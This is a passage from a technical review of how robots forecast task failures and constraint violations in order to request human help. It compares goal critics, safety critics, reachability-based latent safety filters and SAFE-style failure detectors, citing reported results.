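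The outcome also depends on how good the help is. *Q-OIL* scored human takeovers by how far they advanced a robot towards its goal, and found that 30 percent left it further away. If an expert fails to rescue an attempt after a well-timed alarm, the failure still counts against the predictor.

Testing a failure predictor directly requires attempts that run to the end without human help. Li and colleagues used 150 such rollouts on each of four simulated household tasks to compare ThriftyDAgger's combined rule with their own progress-based detector. Their detector's peak accuracy, with failures and successes weighted equally, was higher on every task and at least 0.96. In their tests on a real arm, ThriftyDAgger often requested help during attempts that were going well, especially in early rounds. They did not test the rule's risk estimate separately from its measure of unfamiliarity, so the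 false alarms may not come from the critic.

Hoque and colleagues also tried the method on a physical surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The critic received a 64-by-64-pixel camera image instead of exact positions. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and all 15 with human help. HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 alone and all 15 with help, and behavioural cloning never succeeded. This shows that the method can work from images, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much the risk estimate contributed, because it did not test a version without the critic.

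### Learning from the outcomes of whole attempts

A value function can also learn without backups, from the final outcome of each attempt. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, did this for wheeled robots that had to open latched doors in office buildings. They gave each finished attempt an outcome r of 1 for success or −1 for failure, and every frame in it the label

G = γ^Δ · r,

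where Δ is the distance from that frame to the end of the attempt. The policy network got an extra output that learned to predict G. The robot stops and requests help when this value stays below a threshold for a set number of frames.

These values are harder to convert into probabilities than ThriftyDAgger's. Far from the end of an attempt, γ^Δ is small, so the label is close to 0 whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and a clear warning can come only fairly late. In one of the paper's examples, the value starts near 0, stays positive while the door swings open, and falls below −0.3 just before the robot's elbow hits the frame.

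Gokmen and colleagues tested the predictor itself on more than 2,000 recorded real attempts. The best version of the predictor detected 81 percent of failures, and 86 percent of its alarms were correct. A classifier that gave every frame of an attempt the same label detected 74 percent, with 73 percent of alarms correct. The best version measured Δ by how much the camera image changed instead of by elapsed time. When a robot stands still, its camera records nearly identical frames, and the network would have to assign them different values if Δ measured elapsed time.

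According to the paper's introduction, the robot would request help needlessly in 14 percent of successful attempts. But that figure appears to be the share of alarms that were false, since 86 percent of alarms were correct. The published overall accuracy of 89 percent implies that about a third of the test attempts failed and that the robot would have interrupted roughly 7 percent of the successful ones.

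The policy that Gokmen and colleagues intended to deploy succeeded 85 percent of the time. If the predictor kept its error rates on this policy, it would catch about 12 of the 15 failures in 100 attempts and raise about 6 false alarms, so a third of its requests would be unnecessary. It might do worse, because it learned from more than 100 older policies. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each new policy is better than the last, which would make the predicted values too low and cause the robot to ask for help too readily.

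### Why a good forecast is a value function

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) evaluates running forecasts of success by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best forecast under this score is the actual chance of success given everything observed so far. For example, if 70 of 100 attempts that reach a certain situation go on to succeed, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25, which is worse. The paper proves that the best forecast equals the policy's value function when success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting.

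They therefore used backups to train a predictor for vision-language-action models. The target at the last step of each attempt is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The target at every earlier step is the predictor's own forecast for the next step. Failed attempts thus get an explicit target of 0, which ThriftyDAgger's published loss lacks. The network also has a memory of earlier steps, so it can in principle take elapsed time into account.

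The comparison below covers two ways of training the same network design on the same inputs, which come from inside the policy. The first labels each step with the final outcome of the attempt, as in SAFE, a failure detector from 2025. The second uses backups. The predictors' training data included all the tasks. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark, and the WidowX and Franka results come from real arms.

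| Policy and test | Brier score, outcome labels | Brier score, backups | AUROC, outcome labels | AUROC, backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.204 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.220 | 0.150 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

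Backups improved the Brier score, where lower is better, in all six tests. On the Franka arm, half of the recorded attempts succeeded, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The network with outcome labels did only slightly better. AUROC improved clearly in three tests and barely changed in the others. With UniVLA, the Brier score nearly halved while AUROC stayed the same, so the forecasts became more accurate as probabilities but no better at ranking failures above successes. That improvement would not help a rule like ThriftyDAgger's, which uses only the ranking.

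Backups probably help because an outcome label marks every frame of a failed attempt as a failure, including those from before anything went wrong. A backup bases each frame's estimate on what usually follows that frame, so it can draw on successful attempts that passed through similar states. Cai and colleagues also found that backups helped in AIM, although its labels record deviation instead of failure. Without backups, the driving policy's success rate fell from 82 to 57 percent.

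### When the value is too smooth to raise an alarm

Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, ran a value predictor beside a vision-language-action model that controlled two robot arms making sandwiches. They saw the same problem with blaming a whole attempt, and solved it by having someone mark the stage at which the attempt failed. The predictor's training target rises as it would in a successful attempt until that stage begins, then shrinks.

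The target changes by only 1 percent every half-second, so two seconds after a mistake it has fallen about 4 percent, far too little to set off an alarm reliably. In one test, the robot skipped the lettuce after someone disturbed it, but the value barely changed.

Sa and colleagues therefore added a second output, trained to recognise mistakes. Its labels came from people marking mistakes in recordings and from the moments when operators had taken control. Training on both kinds of label, rather than only the marked mistakes, raised the share of mistakes it flagged before the operator reacted from 35 to 95 percent, and its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. These figures measure agreement with the operators' decisions to take over, because those decisions also supplied the test labels. The alarm now comes from this second output, which is not a value function. It detects that something is going wrong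 now but does not estimate whether the robot could still finish alone.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, still use a value function but compute a different score from it. They argue that a low value alone is an unreliable trigger, since a robot often passes through low-value states while it makes contact with an object or adjusts its grip. Their score adds up how far recent gains in value fall short of an expected gain per step, then multiplies the total by 1 − V, where V is the current value. A long stall therefore raises the score more than a brief dip does. Near the goal, 1 − V is small, so the same stall raises the score less. A robot that stalls with the ring just above the peg would get a lower score than one that stalls at the start, even though it may need the most help during precise insertion.

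When UniIntervene raises an alarm, a learned recovery policy first steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. In five real tasks, this cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 percent, while average success after training rose from 81 to 88 percent. The reduction depends on the quality of the recovery policy as well as the timing of the alarm, so, like ThriftyDAgger's success with help, it is limited evidence of how well the predictor works.

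### Estimating whether help would make a difference

The risk of failure can be high even when an expert could do no better. If the ring has bent and no longer fits over the peg, the goal critic should output a risk near 1, but a request would waste the expert's time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a Q-function with two outputs, one for the value of continuing alone and one for the value of asking. The robot asks when asking has the higher value.

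They tested this on robots that explore tunnel-like spaces, where an operator can help by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The predictor learned from 134 recorded missions, extended with simulated operators. At each step, the robot earns 1 if it has explored new ground and loses 1 if it has not. A request that leads to no progress after the operator steps in also costs 1. A request followed by useful help earns

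1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δarea)),

where Δarea is the additional area explored after the intervention. This reward is at least 6 even when the help adds almost nothing, and approaches 11 as the gain grows. The formula thus strongly favours asking wherever help has usually produced some progress, however little.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a simple rule that called the operator when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. They report that their method led to more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary requests than the rule did, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. Novices benefited most, and experts did no worse.

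## How are constraint violations forecast?

Constraint violations can be forecast with a safety critic, a Q-function that estimates the discounted probability of a violation. A goal critic cannot distinguish violations from other failures. It gives a jammed ring and a toppled stand the same high risk because neither attempt will reach the goal, even though only the toppled stand violates a constraint. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used a safety critic to decide when a learned recovery policy should take over from the task policy while the robot was still learning its task. They suggest that the same critic could call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is too hard to learn.

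### Learning from violations instead of goals

Let c be 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The safety critic's training target is

y = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the robot's control system takes in the next state. A violation ends the attempt, so nothing after it counts. The rule is the goal critic's backup with a violation in place of the goal. The definition comes from a paper that one of the Recovery RL authors, Krishnan Srinivasan, led in the same year, which used the critic to restrain a policy during training.

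In Recovery RL, the critic scores each action before the robot carries it out. If the score exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses a replacement. Because the critic scores the action together with the state, Recovery RL can block a bad action while the robot is still in a safe state. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher score because it is the more cautious estimate.

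The two critics disagree about several situations in the ring task:

| Situation | Goal critic's risk | Safety critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| The ring is moving through open air | Low | Low |
| The ring has jammed on the peg | High | Low |
| The gripper is about to knock over the stand, with the ring still in hand | High | High |
| The ring is on the peg, and the gripper is about to catch the stand as it withdraws | Low | High |

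A robot that stands still is safe by the safety critic's definition, so a system that must also detect stalled attempts needs another predictor.

Goal critics and safety critics also fail in opposite ways when their training data contain too few of the events they learn from. If no recorded step reaches a goal, all of a goal critic's estimates shrink towards 0, which means a risk of 1, so the robot constantly asks for help. If no recorded step violates a constraint, the safety critic's estimates also shrink towards 0, but here 0 means perfect safety, so the robot never asks. The safety critic's failure is more dangerous, and any robot that works reasonably well will have few violations in its recordings. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced violations on purpose, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle.

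### How the discount sets the warning time

If a violation is certain to happen in k steps, the safety critic's score should be γ^k. The alarm comes once γ^k exceeds the threshold ε, which happens when

k < ln ε / ln γ.

With a threshold of 0.3, this gives about 11 steps of warning at γ = 0.9 and about 120 at γ = 0.99, or about 1 second and 12 seconds for a robot that takes ten actions a second.

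Recovery RL used much lower discount factors (γ), from 0.5 to 0.85, with thresholds (ε) between 0.05 and 0.35. By the same formula, the longest warning for a violation that was certain to happen was 2 steps in a simulated maze (γ = 0.5, ε = 0.15) and 8 steps in a task where another arm swept through the workspace (γ = 0.85, ε = 0.25). On the real robot it was 5 steps. A recovery policy can work with such short notice because it takes over immediately, but a person would need more time.

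Raising γ has a price. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic's scores for several discount factors and found that when γ was too high, the risk around obstacles spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. A simple case shows how this can happen even with a perfect critic. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of a violation at every step, wherever it is. Its score is then

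0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ),

which is about 0.08 at γ = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot never raises an alarm at the lower discount factor and always does at the higher one. The permanent alarm is justified in a sense, since this robot lasts only 100 steps on average, but it doesn't tell the expert when to step in.

As with the goal critic, a smaller γ makes the score depend on timing as well as probability. At γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to occur in 11 steps scores 0.31, about the same as a 35 percent chance of one at the next step. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm therefore gives 11 steps of warning for a certain violation, but only 4 if the chance of an eventual violation is 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would extend the warning for a certain violation to 28 steps, but a 6 percent chance of a violation at the next step would then trigger the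 alarm.

### Did Recovery RL's alarms come in time?

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to reach a target using camera images alone, without touching obstacles. They scored each method by dividing its successes during training by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the real robot.

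This ratio depends on the recovery policy as much as on the critic. In a task where the robot had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling the others, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the physics did much better than one that chose its actions directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning made up for errors in the critic.

They also counted how many violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control, which says more about the alarms:

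| Task | Direct recovery policy | Planning recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Avoiding obstacles on the real robot, from images | 0% | – |

In the ordinary block task, almost every violation came after an alarm. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider this encouraging for human help, because the critic had detected the danger and only the rescue had failed. But they note that late alarms are also counted as failed rescues. In this task, a violation that is certain to happen gets at most 6 steps of warning, so late alarms could account for many of these failures. On the real robot, by contrast, every violation happened without an alarm.

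### Fleet-DAgger's safety critic

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a safety critic to request supervision for 100 simulated robots. Ten trained programs acted as supervisors, and each could help only one robot at a time, so the system had to rank the requests. Its ranking rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), puts robots that have already violated a constraint first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots whose safety critic gives a score above 0.5. In the three tasks, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged ANYmal robot had to walk without falling, and a four-fingered AllegroHand had to manipulate a cube without dropping it. After a violation, the robot can do nothing until a supervisor performs a hard reset, which returns it to a starting position.

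To collect violations, the researchers ran a behaviourally cloned policy and let it make mistakes. They then trained the critic for 3,000 steps, filling 25 percent of each batch with violations. The last column below shows how much this increased the ratio of violations to ordinary steps in training, compared with the initial data.

| Task | Recorded steps | Violations | Share | Weight of one violation |
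|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 19,625 | 376 | 1.9% | 17 |
| ANYmal | 19,938 | 63 | 0.3% | 105 |
| AllegroHand | 19,954 | 47 | 0.2% | 141 |

This sampling can inflate the scores, as can the extra goal steps in ThriftyDAgger's batches. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish between 100 recorded steps and one of them ends in a violation, so the true chance of a violation is 1 percent. With the weights above, the critic would estimate this chance at about 15 percent for the humanoid and 59 percent for the hand. The threshold is 0.5 in every task, so the same small risk would trigger a request from the hand but not from the humanoid. New data collected during operation change these weights, so the same threshold may correspond to a different true risk over time, even within one task.

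C.U.R. led to fewer hard resets during training than the other ranking rules on the humanoid and ANYmal, but to more on AllegroHand. The researchers then ran each finished policy for another 10,000 time steps, during which supervisors could reset the robots but not steer them:

| How the fleet chose whom to help in training | Humanoid resets | ANYmal resets | AllegroHand resets | AllegroHand successes |
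|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering by supervisors | 11,925 | 1,134 | 523 | 70 |
| At random | 340 | 232 | 2,954 | 7,360 |
| By uncertainty, then violations | 570 | 109 | 1,765 | 3,032 |
| By uncertainty and a goal critic, then violations | – | – | 1,398 | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 289 | 64 | 2,344 | 6,033 |

These figures measure the policies themselves, since no predictor could request steering during the test. C.U.R.'s policies fell least often on the two walking tasks. On AllegroHand, the policy trained without steering needed the fewest resets, presumably because it barely moved the cube and so rarely dropped it, but it reached only 70 goals. The C.U.R. policy needed 0.39 resets per success, about the same as the policy trained with random help (0.40) and slightly more than the one trained with a goal critic (0.33).

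Hoque and colleagues suspect that prioritizing resets caused the reversal on AllegroHand. The task was too hard for the policy to learn in the available time, so resetting a robot promptly gave it another chance to drop the cube. In a further experiment, a rule that prioritized resets without a risk term also led to more resets on AllegroHand, which supports this explanation. The small number of violations in the initial data is a less likely cause, since ANYmal's initial data had only 16 more and ANYmal showed no reversal.

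The evidence for the risk term is weaker. Hoque and colleagues compared the full C.U.R. rule with versions that lacked some of its parts. The full rule produced the most successes, and the most reward per unit of supervisors' time, in all three tasks. But they describe it as only competitive with the reduced versions on hard resets, which a forecast of violations should reduce. Unlike the reduced versions, the full rule also ignored violations for an initial period so that supervisors could spend their time steering. Its lead therefore can't be attributed to the risk term alone.

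C.U.R. beat the other methods by only a small margin when four real robot arms pushed cubes around a table. The safety critic worked from overhead images in this experiment, and Hoque and colleagues conclude from the small margin that an accurate critic is harder to train from images than from exact positions. But the margin could have other causes, since each method had only three short trials. Recovery RL provides more direct evidence, because its real robot also worked from images and raised no alarm before any of its violations. However, most violations in Recovery RL's image-based maze did follow an alarm, so the difficulty isn't universal.

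### The worst margin along the best future

A safety critic learns only from whether a violation happened, so a near miss and a pass at a safe distance get the same label. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, instead starts from a safety margin ℓ(s) that is positive in acceptable states and negative in violating ones. This margin is often the distance to an obstacle. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state s onward if it always takes the safest available action.

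Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from the stand and moving towards it. If the hardest possible braking would stop it 4 centimetres short, the value is 4. If the gripper is moving so fast that it will hit the stand even under full braking, the value is already negative, although the gripper is still 20 centimetres away. The value obeys

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over the actions available in s, each of which leads to a next state s′.

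A neural network can't reliably learn V from this equation because it can have many solutions. If the margin is 1 everywhere, V = 1 satisfies it, but so does V = 0.5 or V = −3. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }.

With a margin of 1 everywhere, only V = 1 satisfies this equation. In general, each update reduces the largest difference between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge on one answer, which approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

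The discount affects the warning time here too. The crudest margin is 1 for every acceptable state and −1 for every violation. With this margin, if a violation is unavoidable in k steps, the discounted equation gives V = 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.9, this is negative only in the last 6 steps before the violation, even if the violation became unavoidable much earlier. With the same margin, V always equals 1 − 2Q, where Q is the score of a safety critic that assumes the safest action at every step. The two methods therefore produce the same alarms if they use the same discount, matching thresholds and the same assumption about what the robot does next. Reachability's advantage comes from margins that vary by degree, which let the value fall as the robot gets closer to a violation.

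### Latent safety filters

Distance can serve as the margin for collisions, but not for spills, such as sweets falling from an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn the margin from labelled images. They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier learns which latent states show a failure, and its output serves as the margin. They then train the reachability value on futures that the world model generates, so the real robot doesn't have to cause more spills. The latent safety filter checks the predicted outcome of each action and, if the value falls below a threshold, replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

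For a simulated car that had to avoid one obstacle, the exact value could be computed. The filter, which received only images and the car's heading, correctly classified 97.6 percent of states as either safe or certain to end in a collision. A version given the car's exact position classified 98.0 percent correctly.

In a harder test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that used a safety critic, and ran each version from 50 starting positions:

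| Filter | Safe successes | Violations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability value, threshold 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

At the stricter threshold, the safety critic mostly kept the arm from doing its task. The reachability filter did not, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in violations is less certain, with 10 runs (20 percent) for the reachability filter and 14 (28 percent) for the critic. Both filters assumed the safest action at every step, so the assumption about who acts next can't explain the result. The thresholds may explain part of it. With margins of exactly 1 and −1, a value of 0.4 would correspond to a safety critic score of 0.3, and Nakamura and colleagues tested the critic only at much stricter settings. However,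 the learned margins need not follow that scale, and a looser threshold is unlikely to have prevented more violations.

In tests on a real arm, a deliberately careless policy lifted a bag of Skittles by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 lost only a single sweet. A careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The filter also overrode a human operator who pulled the bag up too sharply, so handing control to a person doesn't remove the need for a violation forecast.

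Later work addresses weaknesses of this design. A new constraint normally requires a new value function, but *AnySafe* (2025) trains one on many possible constraints, so a user can specify what to avoid with an image. Errors in the world model are harder to address. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model's training data never showed the robot entering the failure region, and when the model simulated this, it predicted that the robot would jump straight to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions will miss the danger.

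Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one later obtained from the camera. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest value within that radius. They tested this on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. Earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle, while theirs detected the growing errors and steered away in time. They also report fewer failures than with earlier filters on real hardware.

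A safety filter can raise false alarms when the network gives a safe and an unsafe situation nearly the same latent state, because a cautious filter then has to refuse the same action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by sorting recorded steps into groups with similar latent states and actions. If a group contains 40 safe steps and one unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all 41 to block the unsafe one. The share of all safe steps that fall into groups that also contain an unsafe step is the lowest false-alarm rate such a filter can achieve on the data without missing a violation.

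In a simulated navigation task, researchers compared three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate network that learns only about safety. The separate network kept safe and unsafe steps most distinct. At the same permitted rate of missed violations, its filter also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. SafeDAgger's classifier resembles the first design because it reuses features the policy learned for steering.

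### Whose actions does the forecast assume?

A forecast that assumes the safest possible actions predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, not whether its own policy will cause one. When Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recording in which the arm toppled the blocks, their filter's value turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, and the blocks lay flat at step 28. This 14-step warning came too late for a rescue, because by the filter's estimate no action of the arm could still save the blocks. A request for human control must therefore come while the value is still positive. Nakamura and colleagues set their thresholds at 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0 to allow for errors and delays in the system, but a person would need a larger allowance.

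The forecast assumes the robot will take the safest action available, but it considers only actions the world model learned from its training data. With a world model trained only on a car driving straight or turning left, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where the car could escape only by turning right.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, keep the idea of a worst future margin but assume that the robot continues with its own policy. Their predictor forecasts whether a humanoid robot will fall or be hit by a ball if nobody intervenes. They found that the discounted equation learns this poorly, because each update carries information about a fall back by only one step. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps in the recording, takes the worst margin on the way, and only sometimes adds the network's own estimate for what follows. They measured the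 time from the first alarm to the violation as a share of the longest warning possible:

| Training method | Simulation, flat ground | Simulation, rough ground | Simulation, thrown balls | Real robot, flat ground | Real robot, thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted equation, 1 step | 22% | 22% | 23% | 62% | 14% |
| Random look-ahead, 2 steps on average | 57% | 52% | 45% | 84% | 49% |
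| Random look-ahead, 100 steps on average | 100% | 98% | 99% | 81% | 74% |

A predictor that raised the alarm at every step would also score 100 percent, so a high score alone is weak evidence of a good predictor. But such a predictor would estimate the margins badly, whereas the 100-step version's estimates on flat ground had a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the discounted equation. The scores were also near perfect partly because something disturbed the robot at the start of each simulated attempt, which often made the danger visible from the beginning. On the real robot, the longest look-ahead lost its advantage on flat ground. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy joint sensors made the distant future too hard to predict.

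Recovery RL trains its critic on a target that uses the next action of the whole system, including the recovery policy, so an action scores as safe if the recovery policy can usually repair its effects. If a person replaced the recovery policy and the critic learned from the person's rescues, it would learn to score any situation the person can still rescue as safe. The robot would then request help later and later, approaching the last moment at which a rescue works. A safety critic could avoid this by using the robot's own next action in its target, as ThriftyDAgger's goal critic does.

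| Forecast | Who acts after the scored moment | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability | The robot's own policy | The robot will violate a constraint if left alone |
| Recovery RL | The robot's policy, with the recovery policy taking over when needed | A violation is likely even with the recovery policy's help |
| Mootz and colleagues | One proposed action, then a fixed backup policy | After this action, the backup policy could not prevent a violation |
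| Nakamura and colleagues | The safest known action at every step | Nothing the robot can do will prevent a violation |

Suppose the robot's policy will drive the gripper into the stand in 30 steps, the arm needs 5 steps to stop, and an operator needs 15 steps to take control. The robot must request control at least 20 steps before the collision. An exact reachability value turns negative only when fewer than 5 steps remain, which is too late. A safety critic that assumes the robot keeps following its own policy, with an alarm threshold of 0.3, raises the alarm 11 steps before the collision at γ = 0.9, which is also too late, and 23 steps before it at γ = 0.95, which is early enough. A robot could also use both forecasts, with the critic predicting whether it will fail without help and the reachability value checking whether the arm could still stop after the operator's 15 steps.

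## What data are the predictors trained on, and must it include failures?

A well-timed request for help prevents the very failure that would have proved the alarm right. Data from supervised operation therefore have gaps, and the next predictor has to learn from them. Where the gaps lie depends on what the predictor estimates:

| The predictor estimates | After an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
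| Action deviation | The expert's action shows whether the policy would have deviated | Nobody labels the state, so a missed deviation goes unnoticed |
| Task failure or constraint violation | The expert takes over, so a false alarm goes unnoticed | The attempt runs to its end and shows whether the robot failed |

SafeDAgger keeps only the frames its classifier flags as unsafe, so a sharp bend wrongly judged safe gets no label, and the retrained classifier can repeat the mistake in the next round. The separate expert recordings, S, offer some protection, but they cover only states the expert reached, and the policy's errors lead it to others.

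A predictor of task failure has the opposite problem. In the invented ring-task counts for the middle threshold, 77 of 100 attempts finish without an alarm, and 5 of those fail. The failure rate in these records is 6 percent, although the policy would fail 20 percent of the time if left alone. The other 23 attempts end with the expert in control. Labelling them all as successes would train the next predictor to expect that a tilted ring usually leads to success, while labelling them all as failures would train it to repeat the 8 false alarms. Leaving them out would discard 15 of the 20 attempts that were heading for failure.

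### What it costs to fill the gaps

The robot can sometimes carry on without help, as in ThriftyDAgger's regular test attempts with the current policy. Suppose it ignores one alarm in ten, chosen at random. At the middle threshold, it would ignore 2.3 alarms per 100 attempts. Estimating the share of false alarms to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 90 ignored alarms, or about 3,900 attempts, and the robot would fail in nearly 60 of those 90 cases. That many failures may be acceptable if each one jams a ring, but not if each one makes a humanoid fall.

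An expert auditing SafeDAgger would instead label random frames that the classifier had judged safe. This causes no extra crashes, but it takes a lot of the expert's time. If one such frame in a hundred has a large deviation, the expert labels a hundred frames on average to find it. A human expert would also have to label the frames without steering, which produced unreliable labels in the experiment by Laskey and colleagues.

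Recent work on large robot policies mostly avoids the problem by collecting unaided rollouts before deploying the predictor. For *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) collected 780 rollouts on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Each task had a fixed length of 200 to 500 steps, and the rollouts total 288,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that would be eight hours of motion, not counting the time spent resetting the objects. Collecting failures takes longer as policies improve, because a policy that fails 5 percent of the time needs about 600 attempts to produce 30 failures.

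### One label for a whole rollout

SAFE predicts failure from the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last hidden layer before it converts them into an action. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model, on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. Features from failing rollouts clustered in one region of the plot, even when the tasks differed. In one rollout, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot.

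The pattern does not hold in every case. The region corresponds to π0-FAST's main failure mode on LIBERO, in which the arm moves into odd positions and leaves the camera's view. Another model, OpenVLA, often freezes or shakes instead, and its failures formed many small clusters. On the real arm, the plot did not clearly separate successes from failures.

A small network turns the features into a score. One version is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) with two layers. It gives each step an output p between 0 and 1 and adds up the outputs so far:

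s_t = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t.

Training minimises

L = Σ_i [ y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t ],

where y_i is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 if it succeeded. The loss pushes the total towards its maximum, t, in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones.

If the robot carries the ring perfectly for 60 steps and jams it at step 61 of 100, this loss treats all 100 steps as failing. It also gives the early steps more weight, because p_1 is included in all 100 totals and p_100 is included in only one.

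The method can still work because carrying the ring looks much the same in successful rollouts, where the loss pushes the outputs down. Since the loss is linear in each output p, the best output for a group of similar steps is 0 if less than half of their weight comes from failures, and 1 if more than half does. Gu and colleagues weight the two classes so that rare failures count as much as common successes, so steps that occur equally often in both have no net effect on the output.

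The other version is an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, which outputs a single score between 0 and 1. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as SafeDAgger's classifier and labels every step with the rollout's outcome, y_i. The SAFE paper prints the formula without its leading minus sign, which must be a mistake, since minimising it as printed would favour wrong predictions. For steps that look alike, the score that minimises the correct loss is the weighted fraction of those steps that come from failed rollouts.

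The table gives AUROC on new rollouts of tasks that were in the training data. The nearest-neighbour method trains no network. It scores each step by the distance of its features from stored successes minus their distance from stored failures. The method in the last column needs no failures and scores how much the policy's successive plans disagree.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | Nearest neighbours | Plan disagreement |
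|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 | – |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, SAFE's networks perform little better than the nearest-neighbour comparison. Most of the performance seems to come from the policy's features and from having examples of both success and failure. Using these features also makes the predictor specific to one policy. Gu and colleagues had to train separate predictors for the two robots in SimplerEnv, a second simulated benchmark, because the two trained copies of the policy represented their inputs differently.

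A predictor can also score well on LIBERO just by counting steps. LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit, so a step count would rank every failure above every success. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before calculating AUROC.

### Finding the steps that went wrong

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many steps are mislabelled when every step of a failed rollout is labelled "failure". The researchers used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, to mark where each failed LIBERO rollout first went irreversibly wrong. On average, this point came 40 percent of the way through OpenVLA's failures and 48 percent of the way through π0's, so nearly half of the steps labelled "failure" came before it.

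Four researchers checked these marks on 76 rollouts and agreed with 91 percent of them. But they saw each mark before judging it and could accept small offsets, so they might have agreed less often if they had chosen the moment themselves.

The early labels are wrong only if they are taken to mean that something has already happened. Their average over many rollouts is still the correct chance of failure, which a predictor could learn with unlimited data. But Park and colleagues trained on 210 rollouts, and with so few, a network can easily mistake incidental details of the failed attempts for warning signs.

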